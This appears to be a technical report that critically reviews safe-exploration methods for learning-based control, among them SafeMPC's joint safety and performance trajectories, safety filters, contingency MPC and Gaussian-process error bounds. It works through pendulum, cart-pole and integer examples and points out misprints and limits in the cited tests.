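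The proof uses the gap between the two thresholds. Some input achieves −α(b) + ε, so the highest upper bound is at least that large. The input with that upper bound has a lower bound of at most −α(b) + ε/2, because no input passed the test. Its interval is therefore at least ε/2 wide and, as with unknown constraints, the information capacity limits the number of such measurements to N. After that, at every point in the safe set, some input passes the test.

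The system must not reach the boundary before then. Capone and colleagues assume a known limit on how fast the state can change, so the controller finishes learning in time if measurements are frequent enough. They prove that if α(b) is at least ε at the start, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ and takes at most N exploratory measurements. The printed theorem requires Δt to be larger than a threshold, but this must be a misprint, because the proof works only if Δt is smaller.

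Δt must be very small. With one state component, a noise level of 0.1, a β of 3, a capacity of 20 nats, and both ε and the slope of b equal to 1, N is about 1,250. If α has slope 1 and the state changes by at most 10 units per second, Δt must be below about 40 microseconds. The formula for β also contains the same mistake about the noise variance as SafeMPC's, and correcting it would make N even larger.

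The main simulations use a Δt of 10 microseconds. The car always had a safe input available from about six seconds on, and a simulated quadrotor from about two, and neither left its safe set. But a real controller would have to update its GP and solve an optimisation problem 100,000 times per second. If it computed velocities from positions measured 10 microseconds apart, a position error of one micrometre would become a velocity error of 0.1 metres per second. The quadrotor also has a thrust limit of 15,000, which by the printed equations means an acceleration of about 1,500 times gravity. This makes it much easier to find an input that avoids the ground.

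At lower sampling rates, some runs of the bandit method failed, though fewer than when the controller explored with random inputs. The method's main weakness compared with SafeMPC is that it applies inputs it has not shown to be safe and relies on learning fast enough, whereas SafeMPC leaves the safe set only with a complete plan for returning. The bandit method explores only when it has no provably safe input, so it learns what it needs to stay safe and does not try to learn the rest of the dynamics.

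## Planning performance separately from safety

Koller and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper that a single plan serves both safety and task performance badly. The SafeMPC proof does not depend on the cost function, so a designer could still have the safety trajectory minimise the task cost as well. For a cart that has to reach a goal, that cost could be the sum of squared distances between the goal and the centres of the predicted ellipsoids.

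Safety and performance are planned separately partly because they need plans of different lengths. A racing car can brake to a modest speed within a few steps, so a short plan is enough to show that it can return to safety. The controller has to plan much further ahead to account for how steering before a bend affects the car's speed after it. Lengthening the safety trajectory is often impossible, because the worst-case regions grow with each step. In the one-dimensional example without feedback, the region's half-width after 15 steps would be about 6.7, although the state must stay within 1 of zero. A single plan for both purposes would also have to end in the safe set, so the choice of each input would depend partly on a return that the controller will probably never carry out.

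The other problem is that an ellipsoid contains every outcome the error bounds allow but gives no probabilities, which an expected cost requires. Koller and colleagues use a cost that levels off far from the goal. In one dimension, with suitable units, it is 1 − exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance to the goal. A state predicted with certainty to be three units from the goal has an expected cost of 0.99. With a standard deviation of 2, the expected cost falls to 0.82, because the state might be close to the goal. At the goal, the same uncertainty raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.55. The controller therefore favours uncertain states far from the goal and avoids them near it. A worst-case cost cannot produce this behaviour, because enlarging the ellipsoid never lowers the cost of its worst point.

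### The joint problem

Koller and colleagues therefore plan two trajectories in one optimisation. The safety trajectory has T inputs u₀, …, u_T₋₁ and predicts ellipsoids. The performance trajectory has H inputs v₀, …, v_H₋₁ and predicts probability distributions X₀, X₁ and so on, using a Gaussian approximation. The optimiser chooses all the inputs together to minimise

E[ c(X₀, v₀) + d·c(X₁, v₁) + … + d^(H−1)·c(X_H₋₁, v_H₋₁) ],

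where c is the cost of a single step and the discount factor d gives later steps less weight. It does so under three conditions:

- the safety trajectory satisfies all the constraints and ends in the safe set;
- each distribution follows from the previous one under the performance model;
- the first r inputs of the two plans are equal, with r at least 1.

With T = 2, H = 15 and r = 1, the optimiser has 16 free inputs. The controller applies only the shared first input to the machine, unless the next optimisation fails and it falls back on the rest of the safety trajectory.

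The safety theorem still holds because the controller always applies the first input of a complete, checked return plan. If the performance model is wrong, the controller may choose a poor input, but it will still have a safe way to return.

Adding a performance trajectory with no constraints of its own does not make a feasible problem infeasible. Any valid safety trajectory can supply the inputs that the two trajectories share, and the remaining performance inputs are unconstrained. But the optimisation problem is larger, so the optimiser may take longer or miss a solution that exists.

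### Correcting a finished plan

A simpler scheme would first find the best performance plan without regard to safety, then search for the safe plan with the closest inputs. Safety filters work this way. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that receives a proposed input from any learning algorithm or a human driver. The filter searches for a backup plan that ends in a known safe set and whose first input is as close as possible to the proposal. If the proposal itself can begin such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged.

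The backup plan resembles a safety trajectory, but Wabersich and Zeilinger handle uncertainty differently. Their filter predicts a single path and tightens the constraints slightly more at each step, relying on the system's ability to correct small deviations. It also keeps the plan out of regions where the model is too uncertain. In their simulated pendulum test, the constraints are 38% tighter at the end of a 20-step plan. With the same settings, a 58-step plan would have no permitted states left at its end, so this method also has a limited horizon.

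The pendulum started hanging down and had to swing up without going more than 5 degrees past upright. A simple learning algorithm with the filter succeeded after eight episodes, about 30 seconds of operation, with no violations. Without the filter, the algorithm violated the constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the amount of tightening by simulation, so the test shows that the filter can work but does not confirm the probability in their theorem.

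A filter works with any learning algorithm, so an engineer can replace the algorithm without changing the safety mechanism. The filter also only has to find a safe plan, which is easier than finding a good one. Koller and colleagues object that the learner and the filter are detached from each other, so the learner may keep steering towards a constraint while the filter keeps correcting it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) makes the same objection and adds that the filter has to run both during and after training, which burdens limited hardware.

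### An example on the integers

Koller and colleagues use an example to show that the nearest safe input is not always a good one. The state is an integer that starts at 0, and at each step the controller adds −1, 0 or 1 to it. The model is exact. Only the non-negative states are safe, and all of them belong to the safe set. State −1 has a cost of −2, state 1 has a cost of −1, and every other state has a cost of 0. Lower cost is better, so the best state is −1, which is unsafe, and the best safe state is 1.

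A performance plan that ignores safety gives the input −1. The safe inputs are 0 and 1, so the filter applies 0, which is closer to −1. This leaves the state unchanged, so the same thing happens at every later step and the system stays at 0. A joint plan that looks one step ahead picks the safe input with the lower cost and moves to 1.

Filters that compare more than one input have the same problem. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes one that sums the squared differences between the proposed and planned inputs over several steps. In the integer example, this filter still chooses to wait, because each step of waiting adds 1 to the sum, whereas moving to 1 adds 4 at once.

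The example is somewhat unfair to Wabersich and Zeilinger's design, because their learner can treat the machine and filter together as the system it controls. It could discover by trial that proposing −1 achieves nothing and proposing 1 lowers the cost. The objection applies fully to a planner whose model leaves out the filter. Even an adaptive learner has to keep relearning what the filter does, because the filter permits more as the model of the machine improves.

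### The joint plan can get stuck too

A longer performance plan brings back the fault that Koller and colleagues criticise, though they do not extend their example to show this. The figures in this subsection are this report's own calculations based on that example, not results from their paper.

As printed, the joint problem requires only the safety trajectory to satisfy the constraints. The performance trajectory may enter state −1 as soon as it no longer shares its inputs with the safety trajectory. Suppose r = 1, d = 1 and the performance cost is summed over three future states. The performance trajectory can wait at 0 for one step, then move to −1 and stay there, for a total cost of −4. If it moves to 1 first, its lowest possible total cost is −3. The controller therefore waits, and because the comparison is the same at every step, it keeps waiting, always planning to enter −1 one step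 later.

The table gives the lowest total cost for each first move. Moving to 1 first gives the same cost whether the plans share one input or two.

| Future states counted | Wait first, r = 1 | Move to 1 first | Wait first, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| 5 | −8 | −7 | −6 |
| 10 | −18 | −17 | −16 |

With one shared input, the controller moves to 1 if it counts one future state and stays at 0 if it counts three or more. With two, both options score the same. (The printed cost also counts the current state, so three future states correspond to H = 4.) A controller that counted three or more future states would even move the system from state 1 back to 0, to be closer to −1. Looking further ahead makes the result worse here because the additional steps are all in a state that the system may never enter.

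The most direct remedy is to constrain the performance plan as well. Then neither first move can lead to −1, so moving to 1 has a lower cost at every horizon. In a real system, however, the performance plan is long and uncertain, and strict constraints on it could make the joint problem unsolvable even when a safe return exists. The controller would remain safe but fall back on its old plan more often. A designer can avoid this by instead adding a large penalty for predicted violations to the cost.

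Sharing two inputs also fixes the fault in this example, whatever the horizon. Both plans must then spend two steps in safe states, which is just long enough to visit state 1 and return to 0. Visiting state 1 no longer delays the imagined move to −1, so the controller goes to state 1, and the same comparison keeps it there afterwards.

But two shared inputs are not always enough. If the rewarding safe state were 2 instead of 1, a controller with r = 2 would get stuck again once its cost included four or more future states, because waiting would have a cost of −4 and going to state 2 would have a cost of −3. With r = 4, enough for the journey to state 2 and back, it would go there. A designer usually doesn't know how long the journey takes, and r cannot exceed the length of the safety trajectory.

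A discount factor below one half would also remove the fault in the original example, at any horizon. But a cost five steps ahead would then have a weight of at most about 3%, which would defeat the purpose of a long plan.

The joint plan is better than a filter that uses only distances between inputs, because it compares the predicted performance of the safe inputs. But this advantage depends on the performance plan being roughly achievable. If that plan relies on states that the safety trajectory will never permit, the controller can reject good safe inputs to pursue an outcome it cannot reach.

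### A safety layer for exploration

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour et al., May 2026) returns to the filter approach to avoid the growing regions of SafeMPC. The paper describes its design as "a variance-seeking objective filtered by a safety layer". A GP learns the difference between the true dynamics and a known linear model, for which the designer already has a stabilising controller.

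The safety layer uses a Lyapunov function V, a quadratic measure of how far the state is from its operating point. At each step, the controller looks for the input closest to the stabilising controller's that makes V fall by a fixed fraction for every model error within the GP's bounds. Because this condition covers only one step, the problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly and reliably.

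The simplification makes the design more restrictive than SafeMPC. A SafeMPC controller may move away from its operating point if it has a plan for coming back, but the condition on V requires the state to come closer at every step. As printed, the design permits an outward move only by relaxing the condition or changing the target. The optimisation includes a variable for relaxing the condition, but the theorem covers only steps where that variable is zero.

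The variance-seeking part has little effect. The term meant to reward uncertainty uses the GP's standard deviation at the *current* state, which the input cannot change, so the term is constant in the optimisation, and the algorithm as listed leaves it out. Exploration seems to come from the target states, which a separate rule selects between runs. This rule combines the GP's mean with its standard deviation, but in 11 of the 12 iterations of the first test, the uncertainty part was less than 5% of the size of the mean. At every target, the standard deviation was less than a sixth of its average over the model. The controller still learned a lot on the way to these targets, but the test does not show that it favoured uncertain states.

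That test used a simulated system with two state variables. Over the 12 iterations, the region the method certified as safe grew by 27.7%, and the model's root-mean-square error fell from 1.11 to 0.03. In a second simulation, the controller kept the water levels in three connected tanks between 45% and 87% for about 2,000 seconds. Neither test had a violation.

These results provide little evidence about the guarantee. During the first three iterations, the GP's nominal 95% intervals contained only 37% of the test points, so the absence of violations cannot be due to reliable error bounds. The tank test was also mild, since the level fell only to 44.8%, just below the limit, without the safety layer. Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on well-calibrated uncertainty and that their guarantee applies step by step.

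### Two plans in other controllers

Other controllers pair an ambitious plan with a safe one, usually to protect against something other than an uncertain dynamics model. In contingency MPC, the second plan is for a specific event, such as a child running into the road. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Alsterda and Gerdes, 2021) optimises a nominal plan, which assumes the event will not happen, together with a contingency plan, which assumes it will. The two plans share their first input but can have different cost functions and dynamics, such as a dry road in one and an icy road in the other.

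Their simplest example shows the benefit of a second plan. A point moves forward by one unit per step towards a barrier ten units away. The barrier is low but may begin to rise at any moment, by 0.25 per step, up to a height of 1. The controller can change the point's height freely, and the cost is the sum of the squared changes. A robust controller with one plan must assume that the barrier will rise, so it starts raising the point at once. By their formulas, the point reaches a height of about 0.39 even if the barrier never moves. A controller with a contingency plan keeps the point at height 0, because it could still raise the point in time after detecting that the barrier is rising.

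Waiting leads to a slightly higher total cost if the barrier rises. If it starts to rise at step 2, the contingency controller has eight steps left and a total cost of 0.125, compared with 0.1 for the robust controller. If the barrier never rises, the contingency controller's cost is zero and the robust controller's is about 0.035. Alsterda and Gerdes can also give some weight to the contingency plan's cost, which makes the controller prepare earlier. They tested the method on a full-size automated car with an obstacle that appeared suddenly.

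An earlier paper, *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019), emphasises that the vehicle "never chooses" between its two plans, because the input it applies always fits both. This is also true of SafeMPC, except when it has to fall back on an old plan.

In multi-trajectory MPC, the uncertainty is in the surroundings. Saccani and Fagiano (2026), in *Autonomous UAV Navigation in an Unknown Environment via Multi-Trajectory Model Predictive Control*, apply it to a simulated drone that measures distances to obstacles with a laser scanner. From each scan, the controller constructs a convex region known to be free of obstacles. The safe plan must stop inside this region, while the "exploiting" plan may leave it, on the assumption that more free space will come into view. The two plans share their first input, so the drone flies towards its target less conservatively than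 with a single plan but can always stop.

If the newest region permits no safe plan, the controller uses the region from the last successful step. That region is still free because the obstacles do not move. Saccani and Fagiano use this to prove that a plan always exists, which has not been proved for SafeMPC.

The drone also needs a procedure that temporarily shifts the target when an obstacle blocks the way. This need probably comes from the same fault as in the integer example. An exploiting plan that ignores obstacles can go straight through a wall, and as long as it does, the controller has no reason to fly around the wall. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) still uses the two-plan structure, as a teacher with full knowledge of the environment.

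These methods set the length of the safe plan by the same logic as SafeMPC. *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) chooses the nominal horizon for good tracking and makes the contingency horizon long enough to reach a safe resting state. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) uses the same pair of horizons when each machine can sense only its neighbourhood.

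Some methods share more than one input between plans. In *Backup Plan Constrained Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability* (2023), a vehicle may have to switch to an alternative destination at an unknown time. The controller therefore keeps backup plans that branch off from the main plan at different steps. A backup plan that branches off after step p shares its first p + 1 inputs with the main plan. This protects later parts of the main plan as well as the next input, but the number of plans grows with the number of branching times and alternative destinations.

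### The cart-pole experiment

Koller and colleagues tested the joint plan in their cart-pole simulation. The cart starts at position −2 with the pole upright and has to reach 2.6, on a rail that ends at 3.0, so it has little room to overshoot. The pole must stay within 90 degrees of upright. The GP starts without any data and learns only between episodes. They ran each experiment 6 times, with 8 episodes of 50 steps each time, which gives 48 episodes for each setting.

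The experiment compared SafeMPC, with a two-step safety trajectory, to a "cautious" MPC that has only the performance trajectory and applies chance constraints to it. The costs are for the final episode and exclude runs with a failure.

| H | Cautious MPC: failures | Cautious MPC: cost | SafeMPC: failures | SafeMPC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
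| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

The cautious controller failed in 42, 5 and 9 out of 48 runs. Even a two-step return plan was enough to prevent all of these failures. Zero failures in 48 independent runs would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and these runs are not fully independent because the episodes of one repetition share their data.

The cost is the sum of squared distances to the goal. The paper prints it with a factor of 0.1, which cannot be right, because SafeMPC's reported cost with H = 5 is over 1,000, and with that factor even a cart that stood at the far end of the rail for the whole episode would score only about 810. Without the factor, a cart that never left its starting position would score 1,079. The reported cost therefore suggests that with H = 5, SafeMPC kept the cart safe but hardly moved it towards the goal.

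A likely reason is that pushing the cart hard towards the goal reduces the distance fastest over five steps, but also tips the pole backwards. The cautious controller can do this because the pole hits the floor only after the plan has ended, and Koller and colleagues attribute its failures at H = 5 to this kind of short-sightedness. SafeMPC has to reject such a push if the system could not return to the safe set in time. To move the cart without dropping the pole, a controller first has to tilt the pole towards the goal by moving the cart slightly away from it. This increases the total distance over five steps but reduces it over 15.

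At H = 5, safety worsens performance less than it appears from the costs, because the figure of 282 comes from at most six runs, and all the others failed. The comparison is worse for SafeMPC at H = 10, where the cautious controller completed about 90% of its runs at a quarter of the cost. At H = 15, safety raised the cost by only about 7%. The longer performance plan evidently reached the goal in ways that also left room for a return.

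Koller and colleagues also ran SafeMPC without a performance trajectory, minimising the distance to the goal along the safety trajectory alone. With safety trajectories of one to four steps, the controller found no reasonable way to do the task. On the pendulum, too, a performance trajectory improved exploration for all but the shortest safety trajectories. The first comparison is biased towards the joint plan. With T = 1, the single plan's cost, as printed, includes only the current position, which no input can change, so every input has the same cost. The two versions also used different cost functions. The result shows that the controller needs to look more than four steps ahead, but it does not separate the benefit of looking further ahead from the benefit of using probabilities.

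### Why longer safety trajectories caused fluctuations

With H = 15, the cost fell fairly steadily from episode to episode when the safety trajectory had one or two steps, but fluctuated more when it had three or four. Koller and colleagues suspect that a longer safety trajectory permits more aggressive manoeuvres, after which the optimiser more often fails to find a new plan. The controller then has to follow its old safety trajectory and recover before continuing with the task. They do not report how often the optimiser failed, and with only six repetitions, some of the fluctuation may be chance.

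The form of the joint problem makes their explanation plausible. The cost depends only on the performance trajectory, so it doesn't distinguish between safe return trajectories except through the shared inputs. With r = 1, a failed optimisation can leave the controller with three inputs chosen without regard to the goal before the backup controller takes over if T = 4, but only one if T = 2.

A designer could therefore give the safety trajectory a small cost term of its own, as Alsterda and Gerdes do for their contingency plan. Koller and colleagues similarly penalised the distance between the two trajectories in the pendulum experiments. This makes the safety trajectory more useful for the task, but a large penalty would again tie the performance trajectory to the cautious one.

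Another remedy is to try a shorter plan, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's safety filter does. When the filter finds no full-length backup plan, it looks for a shorter one before relying on the backup controller. SafeMPC could do the same with its joint problem. The safety proof would still hold, because any shorter plan that satisfies the constraints and ends in the safe set is as valid as a full-length one. The controller could then keep working towards its goal in some of the steps where it now only retreats.

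## Information gained under different exploration strategies

Koller and colleagues also tested the joint plan on a pendulum, where the controller's only aim was to learn the model error g. They scored it by the mutual information between its measurements and g. They varied the length T of the safety trajectory from one step to five, and ran the controller with and without a performance trajectory. Both SafeMPC papers give the results only as charts, so the comparisons below cover only which setting gained more information, not how many nats more.

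### The pendulum test

With θ as the angle from upright, the simulated pendulum obeys

0.0375 θ″ = 0.736 sin θ − 0.1 θ′ + u.

The terms on the right are gravity, friction and the motor torque u, which must stay between −1 and 1. Koller and colleagues say the pendulum falls once it leans too far because of this limit. That cannot be true if u is in newton-metres like the other terms, because gravity's torque never exceeds 0.74, so the motor could lift the pendulum from any position. They may have scaled the torque in their simulation so that 1 stands for a smaller value. If they did not, the controller's short plans, rather than a weak motor, kept it away from large angles.

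The GP starts with 25 measurements from inside the safe set, taken while the backup controller chose the torque. The backup torque is a fixed function of the state, so all 25 points lie on a two-dimensional surface in the three-dimensional space of angle, velocity and torque. They contain little information about what other torques would do. At first, a controller can therefore learn a lot by trying different torques without leaving the safe set.

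In the 2019 paper, the GP uses at most 150 data points, selected by maximum variance. A run that starts with 25 points and adds one per step reaches this cap after 125 steps. The score still counts every measurement, so it can include information from measurements that the controller's model has discarded.

### Static exploration and the length of the return

In the static test, where resets are free, the controller chooses a starting state x₀ and T inputs to maximise

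σ₁(x₀, u₀) + σ₂(x₀, u₀),

the GP's standard deviations for the two state components at the first step. The plan as a whole must satisfy the usual constraints and end in the safe set. The controller therefore measures at the most uncertain combination of state and torque from which it can prove a safe return. The return itself never takes place, because the next reset comes first. Finding the best starting state is a hard optimisation problem, so Koller and colleagues solved it from 25 random initial guesses each time.

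When the controller planned only one step ahead (T = 1), it gained information quickly at first and then levelled off. After 300 measurements, its samples were concentrated around the upright position. Longer plans started more slowly but soon overtook the shorter ones. Four steps gave the best result overall, while five made the controller too cautious, especially early on.

The one-dimensional system from the earlier sections (prior model 1.2x + u, with the input and the safe set limited to ±0.25) shows the same pattern. The table gives the farthest state from which a plan without feedback can return, for three values of the GP's error bound βσ.

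| Steps in the plan | βσ = 0.08 | βσ = 0.04 | βσ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 3 | no plan | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 4 | no plan | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 5 | no plan | no plan | 0.78 |

When the model is poor, the predicted region outgrows the safe set within a few steps, so no long plans exist. As the data improve, each extra step lets the controller start farther out. Better data hardly help a one-step plan, because input strength limits it. Even with a perfect model, a one-step plan could start no farther out than 0.42. Once the controller has covered that small region, every new measurement lies close to old ones and adds little information.

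The example exaggerates the disadvantage of long plans, because SafeMPC plans with feedback. But the pendulum results suggest that feedback did not fully control the growth of the regions in that experiment.

A five-step plan length does badly early on because every plan must have exactly T steps. A controller that could return to safety in two steps may have no valid plan, because the predicted region has to fit into the safe set after the fifth step. Koller and colleagues suggest adapting the length during operation, for example by increasing T when the mutual information levels off. Allowing any length up to five would be better still. With the same data, such a controller could measure wherever a controller with a fixed length of five or less could, so it would not have to detect when to switch.

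The best value of T also depends on how long the experiment lasts. In the table, T = 5 becomes the best choice once the error bound is small enough, so it might also have been best in a longer pendulum run. The difference between T = 4 and T = 5 at the end of the dynamic test was small, and neither SafeMPC paper reports how many times the pendulum runs were repeated.

### Dynamic exploration, with and without a performance trajectory

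In the dynamic test, the pendulum starts in the safe set, and the controller runs for 200 steps without resets, updating the GP after each one. Koller and colleagues compared two objectives.

In the static test, the current state is given, so the controller can choose only the torque. It picks the torque whose immediate effect is most uncertain, provided the system can return safely afterwards. This objective does not reward moving towards a distant region that is worth measuring.

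The other adds a performance trajectory of H = 5 steps, which shares only its first input with the safety trajectory (r = 1). The controller maximises

Σₜ₌₁..₅ (sₜ,₁ + sₜ,₂) − Σₜ₌₁..T (mₜ − pₜ)ᵀ W (mₜ − pₜ).

Here sₜ,₁ and sₜ,₂ are the predicted standard deviations of the two state components after t steps, mₜ is the predicted mean on the performance trajectory, and pₜ is the centre of the safety trajectory's ellipsoid. The matrix W sets how strongly the controller keeps the two trajectories close to each other.

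The performance trajectory increased the information gained at every T except 1. Koller and colleagues call the improvement drastic and attribute it to the additional freedom in planning. With T = 1, a longer plan can achieve little. Every plan must put the next state inside the safe set, so a system that starts there and follows such plans stays there, whereas in the static test it could be reset to a state one step outside. The performance trajectory, however, has no constraints of its own and may head for uncertain states outside the safe set. The controller can never reach those states, but they may still influence its choice of torque, much as the forbidden state did in the integer example.

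After 50 steps, controllers with T = 3 and T = 4 had gained similar amounts of information, so an experiment of that length would have missed the benefit of the fourth step. By 200 steps, T = 4 was well ahead, and T = 3 had improved only modestly. Koller and colleagues conclude that a longer return helps only after a certain number of measurements. This fits the static results, since both controllers begin with the same central region, and the one with shorter returns exhausts its region sooner.

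### Is the benefit from the second plan or from looking ahead?

The dynamic comparison changes two things. The controller with a performance trajectory has a separate plan, and its objective covers five future measurements instead of one. Looking further ahead could explain most of the improvement by itself.

In the earlier example, the vehicle is on a row of cells, with a dead end on its left and ten unexplored cells farther away on its right. The table compares four ways of choosing its next move, again over eleven measurements, and shows how much the choice can matter.

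| What the vehicle maximises | Total information |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation at the next measurement | 3.5 nats |
| Sum of the next five standard deviations, GP updated after each move | 20.8 nats |
| Sum of the next five standard deviations, GP never updated | 3.5 nats |
| Joint information from the next five measurements | 23.1 nats |

With the five-step sum, the vehicle enters the dead end like the greedy one, because the sum counts five measurements of the same cell as if each were the first. After one measurement, the updated GP shows that little is left to learn there, so the vehicle turns round. If the GP is never updated, the objective gives the vehicle no incentive to leave. With the joint information, which counts repeated measurements correctly, the vehicle goes right immediately.

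In this example, looking ahead increases the information almost sixfold without separating safety from performance. A fair test on the pendulum would include a controller that sums the standard deviations along the safety trajectory, but Koller and colleagues did not test such a controller. Their result still supports adding a performance trajectory to the controller they started from, but it does not establish that the second trajectory caused the improvement.

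The two papers also calculate the predicted standard deviations differently. The 2018 version uses mean-equivalent propagation, whereas the 2019 paper describes a method that also carries uncertainty forward from earlier steps. This method is suitable for estimating an expected cost but less suitable for exploration, because using it there rewards motions that amplify old uncertainty. In the one-dimensional example without feedback, a constant GP standard deviation of 0.02 grows to a predicted standard deviation of about 0.07 after five steps. Yet a measurement at that point would provide no more information about g than one at the first step, apart from any overlap between the two.

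### A cheaper model in the same controller

The fixed-size model that Jagdt and colleagues put in place of SafeMPC's full GP in August 2026 starts from the fact that a kernel that depends only on the difference between two points is a mixture of waves. They keep a finite number of frequencies ω from a regular grid, each with a weight w:

k(z, z′) ≈ w₀ + 2 Σ w cos(2π ω·(z − z′)).

The cosine of a difference equals cos a cos b + sin a sin b, so every frequency contributes one cosine feature and one sine feature. With F frequencies and a constant, the model has M = 2F + 1 features, which form a vector φ(z). Learning g then becomes linear regression on these features. If the rows of Φ are the feature vectors of the measured points, the predictions are

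μ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ V⁻¹ Φᵀ y and σ²(z) = λ² φ(z)ᵀ V⁻¹ φ(z), where V = ΦᵀΦ + λ²I.

V is an M-by-M matrix regardless of the number of measurements. For the squared exponential kernel, the weights fall off very quickly at high frequencies, so Jagdt and colleagues keep only the frequencies with the largest weights.

#### The error bound

Dropping frequencies introduces an error that the GP's standard deviation does not include. Let Pg be the part of g that the remaining features can represent. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all points and all numbers of measurements,

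|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ |g(z) − Pg(z)| + βσ(z).

The confidence scale β is still computed from data, but the information is now calculated from the features, and an added term accounts for the dropped part's effect on the measurements. Jagdt and colleagues also prove that the dropped part is at most 2B times the square root of the sum of the dropped weights. A designer can therefore choose a tolerance ε first, then keep as many frequencies as that tolerance requires.

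The extra term in β is at most √N · ε/λ after N measurements. In the pendulum test, ε is a hundredth of the noise standard deviation λ for both state components, so the term is at most 0.2 for 400 measurements and 1 for 10,000, which is small compared with the norm bound B = 20. It could reach 10 after a million measurements, so very long runs need a smaller tolerance and more features.

In a separate one-dimensional test with 200 measurements, averaged over 100 random seeds, keeping more frequencies narrowed the bound towards that of a full GP. However, the number of features needed grows steeply with dimension. If the signal standard deviation is 1, B is 20, the tolerance is 0.000005 and the waves repeat after ten length scales, one dimension needs fewer than 30 features, but three dimensions need on the order of 10,000. A full GP with 400 data points would take less computation than that.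 If the length scales were twice as long, about an eighth as many features would be enough.

The model also represents g as periodic, because it contains only waves that fit the grid. Jagdt and colleagues set the period to 1.2 times the width of the region. For a pendulum angle between −1.25 and 1.25 radians, this puts the upper end only 0.5 radians from where the lower end repeats. Unless the length scale is much shorter than this distance, a measurement at one end reduces the predicted uncertainty at the other. The theorem still holds if B is large enough to allow a periodic function that matches g inside the region, but joining the two ends smoothly may require a larger B than the full GP needs.

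#### The exploration test

The test again uses a simulated pendulum, now without friction. The prior model is linear and has a mass of 0.149 kg instead of 0.15 kg, so almost all of g comes from the difference between θ and sin θ. Over one time step of 0.05 seconds, that difference changes the velocity by about 0.007 radians per second at 20 degrees, the edge of the safe set, and by about 0.30 radians per second at 1.25 radians (about 72 degrees). The initial data from the safe set cover only a small part of the error that the controller will encounter. In angle and velocity, the safe set makes up about 4% of the region.

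Jagdt and colleagues tested dynamic exploration with four-step plans and 50 random seeds. The controller maximised the sum of the standard deviations along the safety trajectory. The feature model and the full GP visited similar parts of the region and achieved comparable mutual information for every amount of initial data. Both stayed within the limits.

In static exploration with two-step plans and 100 seeds, the feature model's computation time per step hardly depended on the amount of initial data, whereas the full GP's increased with it. The feature model was faster with larger data sets. Its times varied more between runs because the number of frequencies needed to meet the tolerance depends on the fitted length scales.

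The controller explored even with the rigorous β, which is at least 22 here (taking R = λ), compared with the value of 2 used in the SafeMPC tests. So the rigorous bounds do not always prevent exploration. But the conditions were favourable. The noise was very small, and Jagdt and colleagues estimated B from noise-free samples of the true model error, which nobody has for a real machine.

A larger weakness of the dynamic test is that the GP was trained once on the initial data and then stayed fixed for the whole run, so the controller could not use its new measurements to avoid repeating itself or to enlarge the region it was allowed to enter. The test shows that the two models produce similarly informative paths from the same initial data, but not that they would still do so after hundreds of updates. The static test did update both models, but its purpose was to measure time. Neither test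 used a performance trajectory.

The overall safety level is also lower than the 95% that Jagdt and colleagues state for their bounds, because that figure applies to each of the two state components separately. The guarantee for both together is at least 90%. A designer who wants 95% jointly can set δ to 0.025 per component, which raises β by less than 0.3.

The charts don't show whether exploration has improved since 2018, because the scores are not comparable. Koller and colleagues used a kernel with linear and Matérn parts, while Jagdt and colleagues used one with linear and squared exponential parts. The noise, the prior models and the amounts of initial data also differ.

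### How strict safety thresholds slow learning

None of these pendulum tests includes a run without safety constraints, so they cannot show how much the constraints reduce the information gathered. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) includes such a run for a system that moves randomly.

The simulated point moves in a plane and must stay in a square from −10 to 10. Random disturbances push it, most strongly near (5, 5). Each experiment applies one control, which consists of two successive directions of travel followed by a feedback controller that steers the point back. The run should end within 2.5 units of the origin, where the experimenter can reset the system. This requirement has the same purpose as the safe set at the end of a SafeMPC plan.

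A kernel method uses the data to estimate the probability that a given control keeps the point in the square and the probability that the point ends in the reset region, each with a lower confidence bound. The method starts from a single control known to be safe. At every iteration, it tries the most uncertain control among those whose lower bounds exceed the required probabilities.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations with allowed failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and once with no threshold. Looser thresholds led to faster information gain and a wider range of controls. The table gives the mean squared error of the learned probabilities over 1,000 predictions.

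| Allowed failure probability | Error, staying safe | Error, reaching the reset region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.701 | 0.692 |
| 0.3 | 0.522 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.374 | 0.370 |
| No threshold | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The errors under all three thresholds are very large, given that always guessing a probability of one half would give an error of at most 0.25. This is probably because the learned probability falls back to zero far from the data, so the model predicts certain failure for every unexplored control. If so, an error of 0.70 means that most of the unexplored controls were quite safe, and that the thresholds kept the method from using many of them.

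Brogat-Motte and colleagues explain that controls whose true probability of being safe is close to the threshold are bottlenecks for exploration. Suppose a control is safe with probability 0.95. To accept it under a threshold of 0.9, the method must estimate that probability to within 0.05, whereas a threshold of 0.5 allows an error of 0.45. The stricter threshold requires estimates nine times as precise, which can take many nearby experiments. If a band of unacceptable controls separates two acceptable regions, exploration never crosses it.

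Even a threshold of 0.9 is far weaker than δ-safety, because it applies to each control and each moment separately, like a chance constraint. The theorem also requires the number of runs per control to grow at least as fast as N^((2ν+n)/(2ν−n)) for N controls, where ν is the smoothness of the dynamics and n is the dimension of the state. For this four-dimensional system with ν = 7 and N = 1,000, that is about 250,000 runs per control, ignoring constants, whereas the test estimated its probabilities from 200.

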